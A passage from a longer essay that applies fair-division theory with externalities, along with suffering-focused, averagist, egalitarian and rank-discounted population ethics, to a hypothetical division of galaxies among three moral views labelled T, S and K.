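Researchers in fair division, a field between mathematics and economics, mostly use a party's own values to compare its outcome with another possible one, instead of adding up different parties' scores. A division is *proportional* if each of *n* parties thinks its portion is worth at least 1/*n* of the whole. It is *envy-free* if no party prefers another's portion to its own.

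Both definitions break down when parties care about each other's portions. *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities* (Mishra, Padala and Gujar, 2022) gives a two-person example that also works with galaxies. Party 1 values owning galaxy A at 6 and galaxy B at 5, while Party 2 values owning A at 5 and B at 6. Giving each party its favourite is proportional and envy-free.

With outside effects added, Party 1 loses 1 if Party 2 gets A, and 100 if Party 2 gets B. Party 2 loses 100 if Party 1 gets A, and 1 if Party 1 gets B. If each owns its favourite, each scores 6 − 100 = −94. If each owns the other galaxy, each scores 5 − 1 = 4, so each party should take the galaxy it likes less.

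This sensible division fails the old test of proportionality. Each party values the pair of galaxies at 11, so it should get at least 5.5, and no division gives both parties that much. Researchers have therefore proposed several replacements:

- *Extended proportionality* requires 1/*n* of the best total a party could get if each item went to whichever holder that party liked best. In the example this is still 5.5, so the test remains impossible to pass.
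- The *average share* takes the value of each item to a party, averages it over all possible holders, and adds up the averages. For Party 1 this is (6 − 1)/2 + (5 − 100)/2 = −45.
- The *general fair share* starts from a party's worst possible outcome and goes 1/*n* of the way to its best. Party 1's worst is −101 and its best is 11, so this is again −45.

Ghodsi, Saleh and Seddighin (2018) argue in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* for using the average share rather than extended proportionality. If a party would most like to own everything, its best total includes no effects from what others own, so a test based on that total ignores those effects. The paper covers only helpful effects, such as the benefit of owning a games console that friends also own, but the argument seems just as good for harmful ones.

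*Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general fair share because of cases like this one. Two parties divide three items, and each scores 0 for an item it owns and −100 for an item the other owns. One party gets only one item, so it scores −200. Reassigning one item to that party would raise its score to −100, which meets the −150 required by the general fair share but not the 0 required by extended proportionality.

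Aziz and colleagues prove that some division always comes this close to the general fair share. The parties take turns, and on each turn a party picks the undecided item whose recipient matters most to it and assigns that item to itself or another party.

The average share and the general fair share always agree when there are two parties, but they can differ when there are three, as S shows. *Externalities in Chore Division* (Sanpui 2023) gives a further definition for dividing burdens, under which a party should bear at most 1/*n* of the loss in its worst possible outcome.

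| Test | S must score at least | Does −0.60 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Extended proportionality | 0 | No |
| Average share | −0.33 | No |
| Sanpui's rule for burdens | −0.33 | No |
| General fair share | −0.67 | Yes |

So whether the division is unfair to S depends on the definition of fairness. The general fair share requires S to be a third of the way up from its worst outcome, while Sanpui's rule requires that two-thirds of the possible loss be avoided. A settlement can meet either standard even if S would prefer an empty universe. Both tests also give the three parties equal claims, which T might dispute if it has 60% because far more people hold its view. The tests don't apply directly to K, because K's gains at home stop at 5% and so don't add up item by item.

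### When maximin guarantees fail

Proportional divisions may not exist when parties have to divide whole items, so researchers often use a weaker standard. A party's *maximin share* is the highest score it can guarantee itself if it sorts the items into *n* bundles and then gets the worst one. In the two-galaxy example, if Party 1 puts A and B in separate bundles, its worst outcome is to get A and score −94. If it puts them together, it might get neither and score −101. Its maximin share is therefore −94.

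If each party cares only about the items it receives, and its values for them simply add up, some division of desirable items always gives every party at least three-quarters of its maximin share. Mishra and colleagues prove that no fraction, however small, can be guaranteed when parties lose something for each item they don't get.

The proof adapts a known case with three parties, 12 items and no outside effects. Each party's maximin share is 4,055,000 points, but every division leaves at least one party short. Because all values are whole numbers, that party is short by at least one point, which is less than one part in four million of its share. Mishra and colleagues then add penalties for missing items, chosen so that every party's total falls by almost exactly 4,055,000. Each maximin share is now positive but no more than 0.1, while every division gives at least one party a negative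 score, which is less than any positive fraction of its share.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody is much further from their maximin share than before. The zero point of the scale has moved, and percentages of a number near zero mean little. Mishra and colleagues restore the guarantee by measuring from the score a party would get with no items. Each party is then sure to get at least three-quarters of the distance from that score to its maximin share. The original guarantee still holds if others' items benefit a party instead of harming it.

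This analysis covers only cases where it doesn't matter to a party which of the others gets an item, but S cares a great deal whether a galaxy goes to T or K. Ghodsi and colleagues handle cases where it does matter by supposing that a party sorts the items into bundles and the others then hand them out in the way that is worst for that party. S can secure at most −0.33, by making three equal bundles, since T will get one of them. With only two parties, cut-and-choose gives each at least what it could secure this way, as long as the chooser decides who gets which bundle.

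### How much envy must remain

Envy also needs a new definition, because if one party takes another's portion, the other must get something else. The economist Rodrigo Velez proposed asking whether a party would gain by swapping portions with another party while everyone else kept theirs. By this test, S envies T, because if they swapped, T would have 20% and S would score −0.20 instead of −0.60. S would gain just as much if T swapped with K, but the test covers only swaps that involve S. A stricter standard, *swap stability*, requires that no party would gain from a swap between any two parties.

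If each party gets a third, all this envy disappears, and the division is swap stable. S still scores −0.33. Swapping equal portions cannot help S, because S objects to what T does with its portion, whichever portion that is.

For two parties dividing a burden, Sanpui shows that freedom from envy and proportionality are equivalent. For three, neither implies the other, although swap stability still implies proportionality. Aziz and colleagues give an example with one item and three parties. Party 1 wants Party 2 to have the item, and no one has any other preference. If Party 3 gets it, Party 1 gains nothing by swapping with anyone, so there is no envy. But Party 1 scores 0, which is below its average share of a third, so the division is not proportional.

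When items cannot be split, envy is again sometimes unavoidable, since two parties who want the same single galaxy cannot both have it. Researchers therefore look for divisions that are *envy-free up to k items*, meaning that for any two parties, the first would not want to swap with the second once we ignore some set of at most *k* items. When parties care only about their own portions, a division with *k* = 1 always exists. Aziz and colleagues showed that this is also true for two parties who care about each other's portions, and for three under more restrictive conditions. They left the general question open.

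Connor, Narayan and colleagues settled this question in January 2026 in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*. They proved that with *n* parties, some division is always envy-free up to a number of items that grows no faster than the square root of *n*, and that a computer can find it efficiently. They also proved that no slower-growing bound holds in general, so one item is not always enough. This remains true if parties value every outcome for an item at either 0 or 1 and never prefer that someone else have it. It also holds if all the outside concerns are about a single party's portion, much as S and K are both concerned about T's.

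For each item and each pair of parties *i* and *j*, the proof takes the item's value to *i* when *i* holds it and subtracts its value to *i* when *j* holds it. Party *i* envies party *j* exactly when these differences add up to more over *j*'s items than over *i*'s own. The task is then to split the items so that the two totals are nearly equal for every pair. This is a well-studied problem in discrepancy theory, the mathematics of how evenly a collection can be divided in many respects at once.

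The bad news is mostly theoretical for a division among moral views. The lower bound that Connor and colleagues derive requires ignoring more than one item only when there are more than about 18,000 parties, and they leave open whether a small counterexample exists. Ignoring a few galaxies would also matter little when there are billions to divide. However, the proofs assume that values add up item by item, so they guarantee nothing for a K that loses everything from a single instance. These divisions also can't change what the parties do with their galaxies.

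### Markets among people who care about each other

The parties might hope to fix a poor initial division by trading afterwards. As the first section mentioned, people who care about others can behave in markets as if they didn't. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) shows this and identifies exactly when it happens.

The condition is the weaker kind of separability from that section, which requires that a person's ranking of the things they might own not depend on what others have. If everyone meets this condition, always wants more for themselves and takes prices as given, the market reaches the same prices and holdings as it would if everyone were selfish.

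Economists usually recommend competitive markets because such markets leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Here, markets guarantee this only for the selfish part of people's preferences. The 2009 manuscript by Dufwenberg and colleagues includes a "Hateful Society" of two people, each of whom dislikes the other's satisfaction twice as much as they enjoy their own. Both would be better off if they threw everything away, but a market would distribute it all between them. In the formula, each has a 50% share and an *e* of −2, well below the break-even point of −1.

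A plain division can also fail when owners care about others. In a simplified version of another of their examples, two people each own one unit of a good and a third owns nothing. Each owner values a unit at 1 in their own hands and at two-thirds in the third person's. Neither will give theirs away, since they would lose 1 and gain only two-thirds. If both gave, each would get a value of four-thirds instead of 1. The million galaxy owners face the same problem, since each wants to keep simulating themselves while the others build happy civilisations.

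Dufwenberg and colleagues find that if any increase in total resources can be divided so that everyone gains, a government could reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the market alone. The example with T, S and K violates this condition, because no number of additional galaxies can make S better off.

They also distinguish caring about what others have from caring about what others could choose. Someone without children may want every family to be able to afford childcare, whether or not they use it. Conversely, K might object to the settlement allowing T to keep servants, even if T never did.

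S could buy galaxies from T just to keep them empty, an option the theorem leaves out. The theorem assumes that buyers take other people's holdings as given and want more for themselves, whereas S wants nothing for itself and would be buying to reduce what T has. These purchases would also help K, whose score would rise by 0.005 for each 1% of all resources that T gave up. K would benefit without paying anything, so it would have a strong reason to leave the buying to S.

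## Meeting the demands of suffering-focused views

Acquiring galaxies just to keep them empty would be an inefficient way for S to get what it wants. S's entire 20% share is worth only 0.20 to it, the loss it avoids by keeping T out. If T reduced suffering by 90% in its existing 60% share, S would gain 0.54 without owning any more galaxies.

Territory matters so little to S because S has no project to carry out there. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding describe empty space, which many people see as a waste, as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful", and deny that adding happy people could improve it. They note that suffering-focused views need not go this far, but S does.

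In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) concluded that people who want only to minimise suffering would need some computing power to work out how to do it, but not vast amounts. They could give other parties stars and planets, and in return those parties would use algorithms that don't suffer, even if these took slightly more resources to run.

### A deal that helps two parties and hurts the third

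Suppose T can cut the suffering in each unit of its resources by 90% if it gives up 2% of the value it gets from that unit. T won't do this without compensation, because its score would fall from 0.62 to 0.608. S therefore offers T some of its own 20 percentage points of territory, and T extends its reformed civilisation to whatever it receives.

| Settlement | T | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.62 | −0.60 | 0.70 |
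| S pays 2 points | 0.628 | −0.062 | 0.69 |
| S pays 15 points | 0.755 | −0.075 | 0.625 |
| S pays all 20 points | 0.804 | −0.08 | 0.60 |

T gains from a deal if it receives a little over 1.2 points, and S would rather give up all 20 points than have no deal. If S gives T 15 points, both do much better than before. The later section on bargaining discusses who should give up points and how many.

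K falls from 0.70 to 0.625, because the practice it condemns now covers 75% of all resources instead of 60%. A deal between two views can therefore harm a third that took no part in it. K loses less when the terms of the deal are more favorable to S.

T and S could protect K with a clause that bans the practice on the land that changes hands, which would leave K at 0.70. But S doesn't care about the practice and the clause would make T worse off, so neither has a reason to suggest it. The reform might also hurt K directly. If T meets S's demand by redesigning miserable workers so that they enjoy serving, S gets what it wanted, but there are then more of the willing servants that K condemns.

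### What each version would accept next door

S is only one kind of suffering-focused view. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguishes four versions by how much happiness counts in each. For each version, the table adds the conditions under which its holders would think a neighbour's share no worse than an empty one.

| Version | Role of happiness | A neighbour's share is no worse than empty if |
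|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | it contains no suffering |
| Lexical | Breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering | it contains no suffering |
| Lexical threshold | Can outweigh suffering only up to a threshold | no suffering passes the threshold, and happiness outweighs the rest |
| Weighted | Can outweigh any suffering, at an unfavourable rate | happiness exceeds suffering by the required ratio |

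The lexical version differs less from the strict one than it seems to. Its holders would rather fill their own share with happy people than leave it empty, but only if they could be certain that nobody there would ever feel the slightest pain. Ord imagines someone in a heavenly garden who pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. On the lexical version, avoiding that one prick would justify giving up everything good in the garden. Since nobody could guarantee a galaxy without any pain, holders of the lexical version would leave their share empty, as holders of the strict version would.

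The threshold version allows neighbours to do far more. Tomasik's *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism* sets the threshold by intensity, so a minute inside a brazen bull, an ancient device for roasting people alive, might be worse than any number of stubbed toes. A conduct term could then ban extreme agony but allow ordinary pains, provided the neighbours were happy enough to make up for them.

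The parties would still have to agree on where agony begins. Tomasik imagines offering someone a large reward for spending a minute in hot water, with a button that stops the pain but forfeits the reward. The temperature at which the person presses the button would measure what is unbearable. But that temperature would vary with the size of the reward, the person's mood and many other things, and Tomasik concludes that supporters of a threshold would simply have to pick where to set it.

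Ord thinks any such line is arbitrary. Agony can be reduced to a pinprick through barely detectable steps, so a threshold between them would make one of those steps infinitely important. Knutsson replies, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, that the value of happiness may grow more and more slowly as its amount increases. If that value approaches a ceiling while the badness of suffering keeps adding up, no amount of happiness can compensate for enough suffering, even without a sudden jump between one pain and the next. Ord considers a limit on what more happiness can add and finds it unintuitive, but bounded views place the same kind of limit on good things generally.

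This reply has an awkward consequence for a growing neighbour. If all the happiness in the universe can make up for at most 100 units of suffering, the limit stays at 100 however many galaxies T settles. So each time T doubles its territory, it has to halve the suffering in each galaxy.

Holders of a weighted view are much easier to satisfy. One such view might have a 20% share and count suffering ten times as heavily as happiness. As the previous section showed, it breaks even if its neighbours devote about 11% of their resources to suffering and the rest to happiness. If the neighbours cut that suffering by 90% and lose 2% of their happiness in the process, the view's score rises from 0 to about 0.80, or 80% of the score if its holders controlled everything. Its holders can also fill their own share with happy people, so they have less reason than S to give territory away.

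If suffering gets a heavy enough weight, though, the difference from S disappears. Tomasik would require more than a million times as much happiness as suffering, and estimates that a typical traditional utilitarian would expect a ratio of happiness to suffering between 1:1 and 10:1 in humanity's future. Starting from 10:1, cutting suffering by 90% would raise the ratio to about 100:1, while reaching a million to one would take a cut of 99.999%.

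A negotiator also needs to know which suffering to reduce first. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* discusses a choice between two outcomes. In one, everybody has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. A view that minimises total suffering favours the torture if the population is large enough, because the pinpricks add up. The reply argues that classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, faces even worse cases, and that all these cases make it plausible to prioritise extreme suffering.

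This matters in practice for a settlement covering billions of galaxies. T might achieve its 90% cut in suffering by eliminating countless minor discomforts while a few people remain in agony. That would satisfy someone who counts total suffering but would be almost useless to someone who cares about the worst of it.

### Reasons to compromise

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* opens with a conflict over the Earth. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to drastically reduce the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. If they fight, each side has a 50% chance of gaining total control. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

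Tomasik suggests that the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. The welfarists would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulations that leave out the painful parts. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory, so both sides would be certain of getting about 60% of what they want instead of having a 50% chance of getting all of it.

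The weaker side can also gain from compromise. Tomasik considers a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. With an illustrative curve of possible compromises, the welfarists get about 34, compared with 20 from fighting, and the ecologists get about 88, compared with 80. The two sides don't divide the Earth between them, so all the gains come from changing what happens on it.

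Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, applies the same reasoning to space. Leaving aside any compromise, Tomasik puts the chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, but still recommends letting others settle it in return for safeguards, because the people who go on developing the technology will end up with most of the world's power. Opposing them has only a tiny chance of complete victory, while a compromise has a better chance of preventing an appreciable fraction of the suffering. Confrontation might also make people despise "suffering reducers" and become less willing to listen to a concern that nearly everyone shares.

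Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) makes a more general case with the example of two clubs that promote rival text editors at a fair. Each club counts half of the other's new members as a loss. If both help to organise the fair, each scores 10. If both work only on their own booths, each scores 7.5. But whatever the other club does, a club scores 10 more by working on its own booth, so each is tempted to leave the organising to the other. The essay answers that there will be another fair next year, so clubs that help can expect help in return. They also earn a reputation for fairness.

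The example depends on how much the clubs dislike each other's success. When both help, each recruits 20 members instead of 15. If each counted the other's recruits as a full loss, it would score 0 either way, and if it counted them as more than a full loss, helping would leave both worse off. S is in an even worse position, because T's expansion harms it and its own expansion brings it nothing. General goodwill that helps everyone grow is therefore no use to S unless T reduces suffering in return. The essay recommends such an exchange, with suffering reducers accepting others' ambitions in space so long as the settlers work harder to reduce the suffering involved.

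### How cheap the reduction would be

The 2% loss to T in its deal with S is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one. Some transfer of points from S to T would leave both better off whenever the reform removes a larger fraction of the suffering than of T's value, as long as S has enough points to give. S has only 20, so it can't compensate T for losing more than a quarter of its value.

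This may be harder to meet than it sounds, because T already regards suffering as bad and will have removed all the suffering it could without a net loss by its own standards. Suppose a unit of T's resources contains 100 of happiness and 5 of suffering, for a net value of 95. If cutting the suffering to 0.5 reduces the net value by 2%, to 93.1, happiness must have fallen to 93.6. T has then given up 6.4 of happiness to prevent 4.5 of suffering. Anyone who gives suffering more than about 1.4 times the weight of happiness would consider that trade worthwhile, but it isn't obvious that T's engineers could achieve it.

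How easily T could meet these demands depends largely on where the suffering comes from. In a 2011 essay, Tomasik expects it to come from wildlife spread to other planets, from detailed simulations of evolution or warfare, and from "suffering subroutines", which are useful parts of larger computations that happen to feel pain. T could avoid the wildlife suffering by not spreading wildlife, unless it values wildlife for its own sake. Suffering subroutines might be much harder to replace if painful learning turns out to be unusually effective. Forethought expects that a minority could bargain for considerable improvements in the welfare of digital beings even if most people cared little about those beings, but only if the improvements require few enough resources.

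S also has to consider what T would have done anyway, a difficulty that *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* raises about political concessions. If T was going to adopt the reform without getting anything in return, S would have scored −0.06. Giving up 15 points leaves S with a worse score of −0.075. S also can't easily observe the suffering in T's territory, a problem that a later section discusses.

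The main problem may be rare disasters rather than ordinary suffering. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something goes badly wrong in T's share and produces 100 times the usual suffering. That chance adds slightly more to the expected total than all the ordinary cases combined. A reform that removed 90% of the ordinary suffering but did nothing about the disaster would reduce the expected total by only about 45%. S might do better to use some of its bargaining power to secure safeguards against disasters.

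Meeting these demands might not require much sacrifice. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that people with many different moral outlooks want to prevent disasters with vast numbers of victims. Such a disaster would also destroy most of what is valuable by T's standards. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Common ground for longtermists* suggests safe development of powerful AI as a shared goal, and perhaps caution about technologies that enable imprudent space settlement.

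### When the suffering is part of what others value

The deal with T works because T values its civilisation in spite of the suffering. Suppose instead that the suffering were inseparable from what T valued, so that removing any fraction of the suffering destroyed the same fraction of the value. For 15 points, T would accept a cut of at most 20%, and S would insist on at least 20%. At exactly 20%, both would be back where they started, at 0.62 and −0.60. No other number of points would help, since S would just be giving T points to undo T's own expansion.

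Some defenders of wild nature seem to hold values of this kind. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". The philosopher Daniel Dennett is glad to know there are predators in his woods even when he doesn't see them, and would find "robot beasties" less satisfying. Tomasik thinks robots would probably have to suffer somewhat to function, so they might not solve the whole problem.

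A compromise over quantity may still work. Someone attached to the Earth's existing wildlife could keep all of it, and among 20 billion galaxies this would add almost nothing to the total that S minimises. But a nature reserve on one planet would not satisfy people who want to spread nature as widely as possible. Marshall Savage, whom Tomasik also quotes, wrote that refusing to carry life to the stars would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude".

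Risk is easier to accommodate. People choose to exhaust themselves, climb mountains and fall in love, and they often think the pain is worth it. Ord uses this to object to every version of negative utilitarianism. If everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, a view that weights suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness would require stopping them, even though this would leave them all worse off. A neighbour would have good reason to refuse a conduct term based on such a view.

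Knutsson and Vinding stress that the victims of severe suffering typically don't consent to it. This suggests a conduct term that permits pains people choose and can stop. The term would have to protect people too distressed to ask for relief, perhaps by stopping the pain automatically. S would still count the climbers' pain as a loss, but the term could remove most of the suffering that nobody chose.

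Punishment is harder to accommodate, because people who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer won't agree to punish only those who consent, or to replace the suffering with a painless simulation. But they don't have to want the crimes to happen. If T's followers can prevent wrongdoing, there is nobody to punish, so both sides get what they want. This fails if T's followers think that ordinary behaviour, or having the wrong religion, deserves punishment.

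### Whether a lexical view can accept a remainder

After the deal, S still scores −0.075 and would prefer an empty universe. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, finds such a preference absurd. If we could create billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom would have a brief toothache, strong negative utilitarianism would imply that we should create nothing. Knutsson and Vinding reply that such judgements may be biased, that rival theories may have worse implications, and that nobody can create a world with so little wrong in it.

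S doesn't have to settle this argument before signing. Holders of strict and lexical views can think an outcome bad and still rank it above one with more suffering. But they can't treat happiness as compensation, so T gains nothing by pointing out how much joy its galaxies contain. T has to offer less suffering, and S can keep asking for further reductions. S could use its last 5 points to secure complete abolition and leave T no worse off than under the first deal, provided T lost no more than about 8% of its value from the whole reform.

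A partial cut in suffering is no use, however, to people who believe that a single instance of it ruins everything. They would do better to hold out for even the slimmest chance of preventing all suffering. If T could never guarantee that, no conduct term would be worth giving up even one galaxy to them.

Others might refuse because of what signing involves. Knutsson and Vinding describe a principle from the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who holds that it is wrong to benefit people with acceptable lives if this means that someone else dies, suffers unbearably or is degraded. If any unbearable suffering remains in T's share for the sake of its happier inhabitants, T violates the principle. It is less clear whether S does. S receives none of the benefits and has greatly reduced the suffering, but it has given T 15% of all resources, knowing that some people there will suffer unbearably.

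## Meeting the demands of averagist, egalitarian and rank-weighted views

Averagists rank worlds by average welfare. This view is non-separable, so unlike S, they can't judge a reform in T's galaxies without knowing what K is doing.

Suppose X and Y are two possible populations and Z is a group that exists either way. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, a theory is *separable* if X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y. In a division of the future, X and Y might be the populations that two plans for one share would produce, and Z might be everyone who lives elsewhere or has already died. Holders of a separable theory can compare the two plans without considering Z.

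The additive views from the first section are all separable, since Z adds the same amount to both totals. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) doubts that additivity matters as much as philosophers suppose, because one can often assign values to a thing's parts so that they add up to almost any total. Brown makes an exception for parts that could exist on their own, and shares of the cosmos are such parts, since T's galaxies could exist with nobody in K's.

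### When a utopia barely moves the average

Suppose an averagist community has one million people at welfare level 10, and its neighbours have 99 million people at level 2. The world average is (10 + 198)/100, or 2.08. Without the averagists it would be 2, so their million excellent lives raise it by only 0.08.

| Change | World average |
|---|---|
| None | 2.08 |
| Averagists rise from 10 to 20 | 2.18 |
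| Neighbours rise from 2 to 3 | 3.07 |
| Neighbours number 9 million instead of 99 million | 2.80 |
| Neighbours never exist | 10.00 |

The averagists gain about ten times as much from a one-point rise in welfare in their neighbours' population as from doubling welfare in their own. If their neighbours can't raise welfare, the averagists would like them to create fewer people, even though every life at level 2 is worth living.

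Their preferences can also clash with S's. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives an example that starts with ten people at level 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. An averagist would therefore rather see a neighbour create one life that is not worth living than two that are just worth living, and S would want the opposite.

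### Inequality between worlds that never meet

Derek Parfit devised a test for whether people think inequality is bad in itself. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) describes a "divided world" of two groups unaware of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version half the people are at level 100 and half at 200, and in the other everyone is at 140.

The unequal version has the higher average, 150, and its inequality can't cause envy or domination, because the groups never meet. Anyone who still thinks this version is worse because it is unequal must believe that inequality is bad apart from its effects. Parfit calls such people *telic egalitarians*.

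One way to express their view is to subtract a penalty for inequality from average welfare and multiply the result by the number of people. The penalty can be a constant, α, times the average gap between two people picked at random. In the unequal world, half of such pairs are 100 apart and the other half are equal, so the average gap is 50. If α is 0.3, the unequal world scores 150 − 15 = 135 per person, below the equal world's 140. If α is 0.1, it scores 145, above the equal world.

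The formula isn't separable. Suppose our half of the world can rise from 140 to 200. With α at 0.3, this raises the world's score per person by 21 if the other half is at 100, but by 39 if the other half is at 200. TheIncrease is smaller in the first case because we pull further ahead of the others instead of catching up with them.

These egalitarians would mainly ask a poorer neighbour to raise its people's welfare, but they might also seem committed to asking a richer neighbour to lower its people's welfare. Parfit raises this as the *levelling down objection*. If the better-off half fell to 100 and nobody gained, telic egalitarians would have to say that the world had become better in one way. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than one where everyone is, but he doesn't recommend blinding anybody.

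The formula leads to the same conclusion. Levelling down removes a penalty of 15 but lowers the average by 50, so the score falls from 135 to 100. Tarsney and Thomas note that raising anyone's welfare never makes the world worse as long as α is below one half. Egalitarians of this kind, unlike someone who cared only about equality, wouldn't give up anything to bring a neighbour down.

### Counting the worst-off first

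Rank-discounted utilitarianism gives each person less weight than the next worse-off person. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, developed a version for populations of varying size. If *w*₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, *w*₂ that of the next, and so on, a simple form with a discount factor of 0.99 is

0.99 × *w*₁ + 0.99² × *w*₂ + 0.99³ × *w*₃ + …

The full version also allows for a critical level and for diminishing returns to welfare. The worst-off person has a weight of 0.99, and the hundredth worst-off has a weight of about 0.37. Someone ranked above 1,000 worse-off people has a weight of about 0.00004.

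The weights never add up to more than 99, however many people there are. A thousand people at level 10 therefore provide 99.996% of the value that an unlimited number at that level could. This limit is how the theory avoids the *repugnant conclusion*, which says that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Asheim and Zuber impose an axiom under which adding people at a given level need not have unlimited importance. In *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) show that this axiom and some uncontroversial conditions are enough to exclude the conclusion.

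Rank weighting makes a community's score depend heavily on what its neighbours do. Suppose a rank-weighted community has 1,000 people at level 10, for a score of about 990. A neighbour then creates 1,000 people at level 2. The new people take the bottom thousand ranks and nearly all the weight, so the score falls to about 198, even though nobody is worse off and the new people have lives worth living. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that adding such lives can make an outcome worse on their theory.

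After that, doubling welfare at home would add 0.04 to the score, while a one-point rise for the neighbours would add about 99. The community would ask for higher minimums everywhere. Helping a particular thousand people wouldn't satisfy it for long, because the next thousand would then be the worst off.

Neighbours who are worse off than everyone at home make the choice between plans there matter less, but don't change which plan is best. Neighbours in the middle of the range can reverse the choice, as an example from Tarsney and Thomas shows. One plan creates two people at level 99, and the other creates one at 98 and one at 1,000. If nobody else exists, the second plan is far better. But if there are also about 1,135 people at level 100, a rank-weighted view with a discount factor of 0.99 favours the first plan, because the person at 1,000 now ranks above all of them and gets almost no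 weight.

### What a total view would lose

Asheim and Zuber use a simple model of population size that shows what would be lost by granting these requests. Everyone who exists gets an equal share of a fixed stock of goods. Suppose a life needs 1 unit to be just worth living, and a life with *c* units is worth 1 − 1/*c*, so each extra unit adds less value than the last. With 200 units, creating 100 people is best on a total view.

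| People | Units each | Value of each life | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 90 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 49.5 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

An averagist in charge of everything would create one person, which would reduce total value by 98%. A 10% cut in population would reduce total value by only 1%, because the last few lives use up goods that would have helped the others almost as much. It would also raise the value of the average life by 10%. A modest limit on population is therefore a promising conduct term, if the averagist has something to offer in return.

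A rank-weighted view with a factor of 0.99 would choose 79 people when the total view would choose 100, but the gap widens as resources grow. With a million times as many goods, the total view would create 100 million people and the rank-weighted view about 1,440. A factor closer to 1 would raise the rank-weighted view's number, but the gap would still widen with more resources.

Minimums can also prevent large gains in welfare. Stefansson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, imagines two otherwise equally well-off generations. The earlier one can make an investment that slightly lowers its own welfare and hugely benefits the later one. Suppose each generation has 1,000 people at level 100, and the investment would put the earlier at 99 and the later at 1,000. The investment is an improvement under the egalitarian formula with α at 0.3, which raises the score per person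 from 100 to 414. The rank-weighted score falls from 9,900 to about 9,805. If the two generations lived in different shares, a rank-weighted view would favor blocking the investment, and nearly all the gain under a total view would be lost.

Asheim and Zuber proposed rank-discounting partly as a middle way for such cases. Utilitarianism justifies any sacrifice by the present generation if enough later generations each benefit a little, while *leximin*, which gives the worst-off absolute priority, never justifies one. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* calls these extremes the dictatorship of many better-off people and the dictatorship of a single worst-off person. A discount factor of 0.99 is hardly a middle way for a population of billions, because it gives almost all the weight to about a thousand people.

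### Why ancient Egypt comes into it

Jeff McMahan raised the best-known objection to averagism in 1981, and Parfit later restated it using the ancient Egyptians. If averagism is true, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A child with a pleasant life raises the average if the Egyptians were miserable and may lower it if they flourished. This seems absurd, since the child and the Egyptians can't affect each other. An averagist's complaint about T's population would also depend partly on how well the Egyptians lived.

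The philosopher Kalle Grill has tried to defend averagism by averaging only among people born at about the same time, then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this removes the Egyptians from our calculations but not from those of their contemporaries. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica would still have to consider how people were faring across an ocean nobody could cross. Parents today might have to avoid a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, so that their child would belong to a smaller cohort. Relativity is also a problem, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant births happen at the same time.

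A similar repair for a divided future would be to average welfare within each share and add up the results. The best plan for a share would then not depend on events elsewhere. But this version has what Tarsney and colleagues consider the decisive flaw in Grill's view. Suppose one share contains people at levels 10 and 6, and another contains one person at 2. The person at 6 moves to the second share, and everyone loses one point in the upheaval. The first share's average rises from 8 to 9, and the second's from 2 to 3. Under this theory, the change counts as an improvement although all three people are worse off.

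Another reply is to count only the people our choices could still affect, which excludes the Egyptians. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it puts people with the same values in conflict. In their example, with names added here, Alice chooses between creating one person at 0 now and one at −1 later. Bob then chooses between adding three people at 5 and one person at 6, and averages only over people still to come. If Alice creates the person at 0, that life is over by the time Bob chooses, so he creates one person at 6 and Alice's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to count that life, and three people at 5 give him the better average. Alice's average is then 3.5, so she chooses the worse life to influence him. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three at 5 to this outcome.

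Limiting the count in this way also wouldn't help at the signing of a settlement, when the negotiators can still affect every share.

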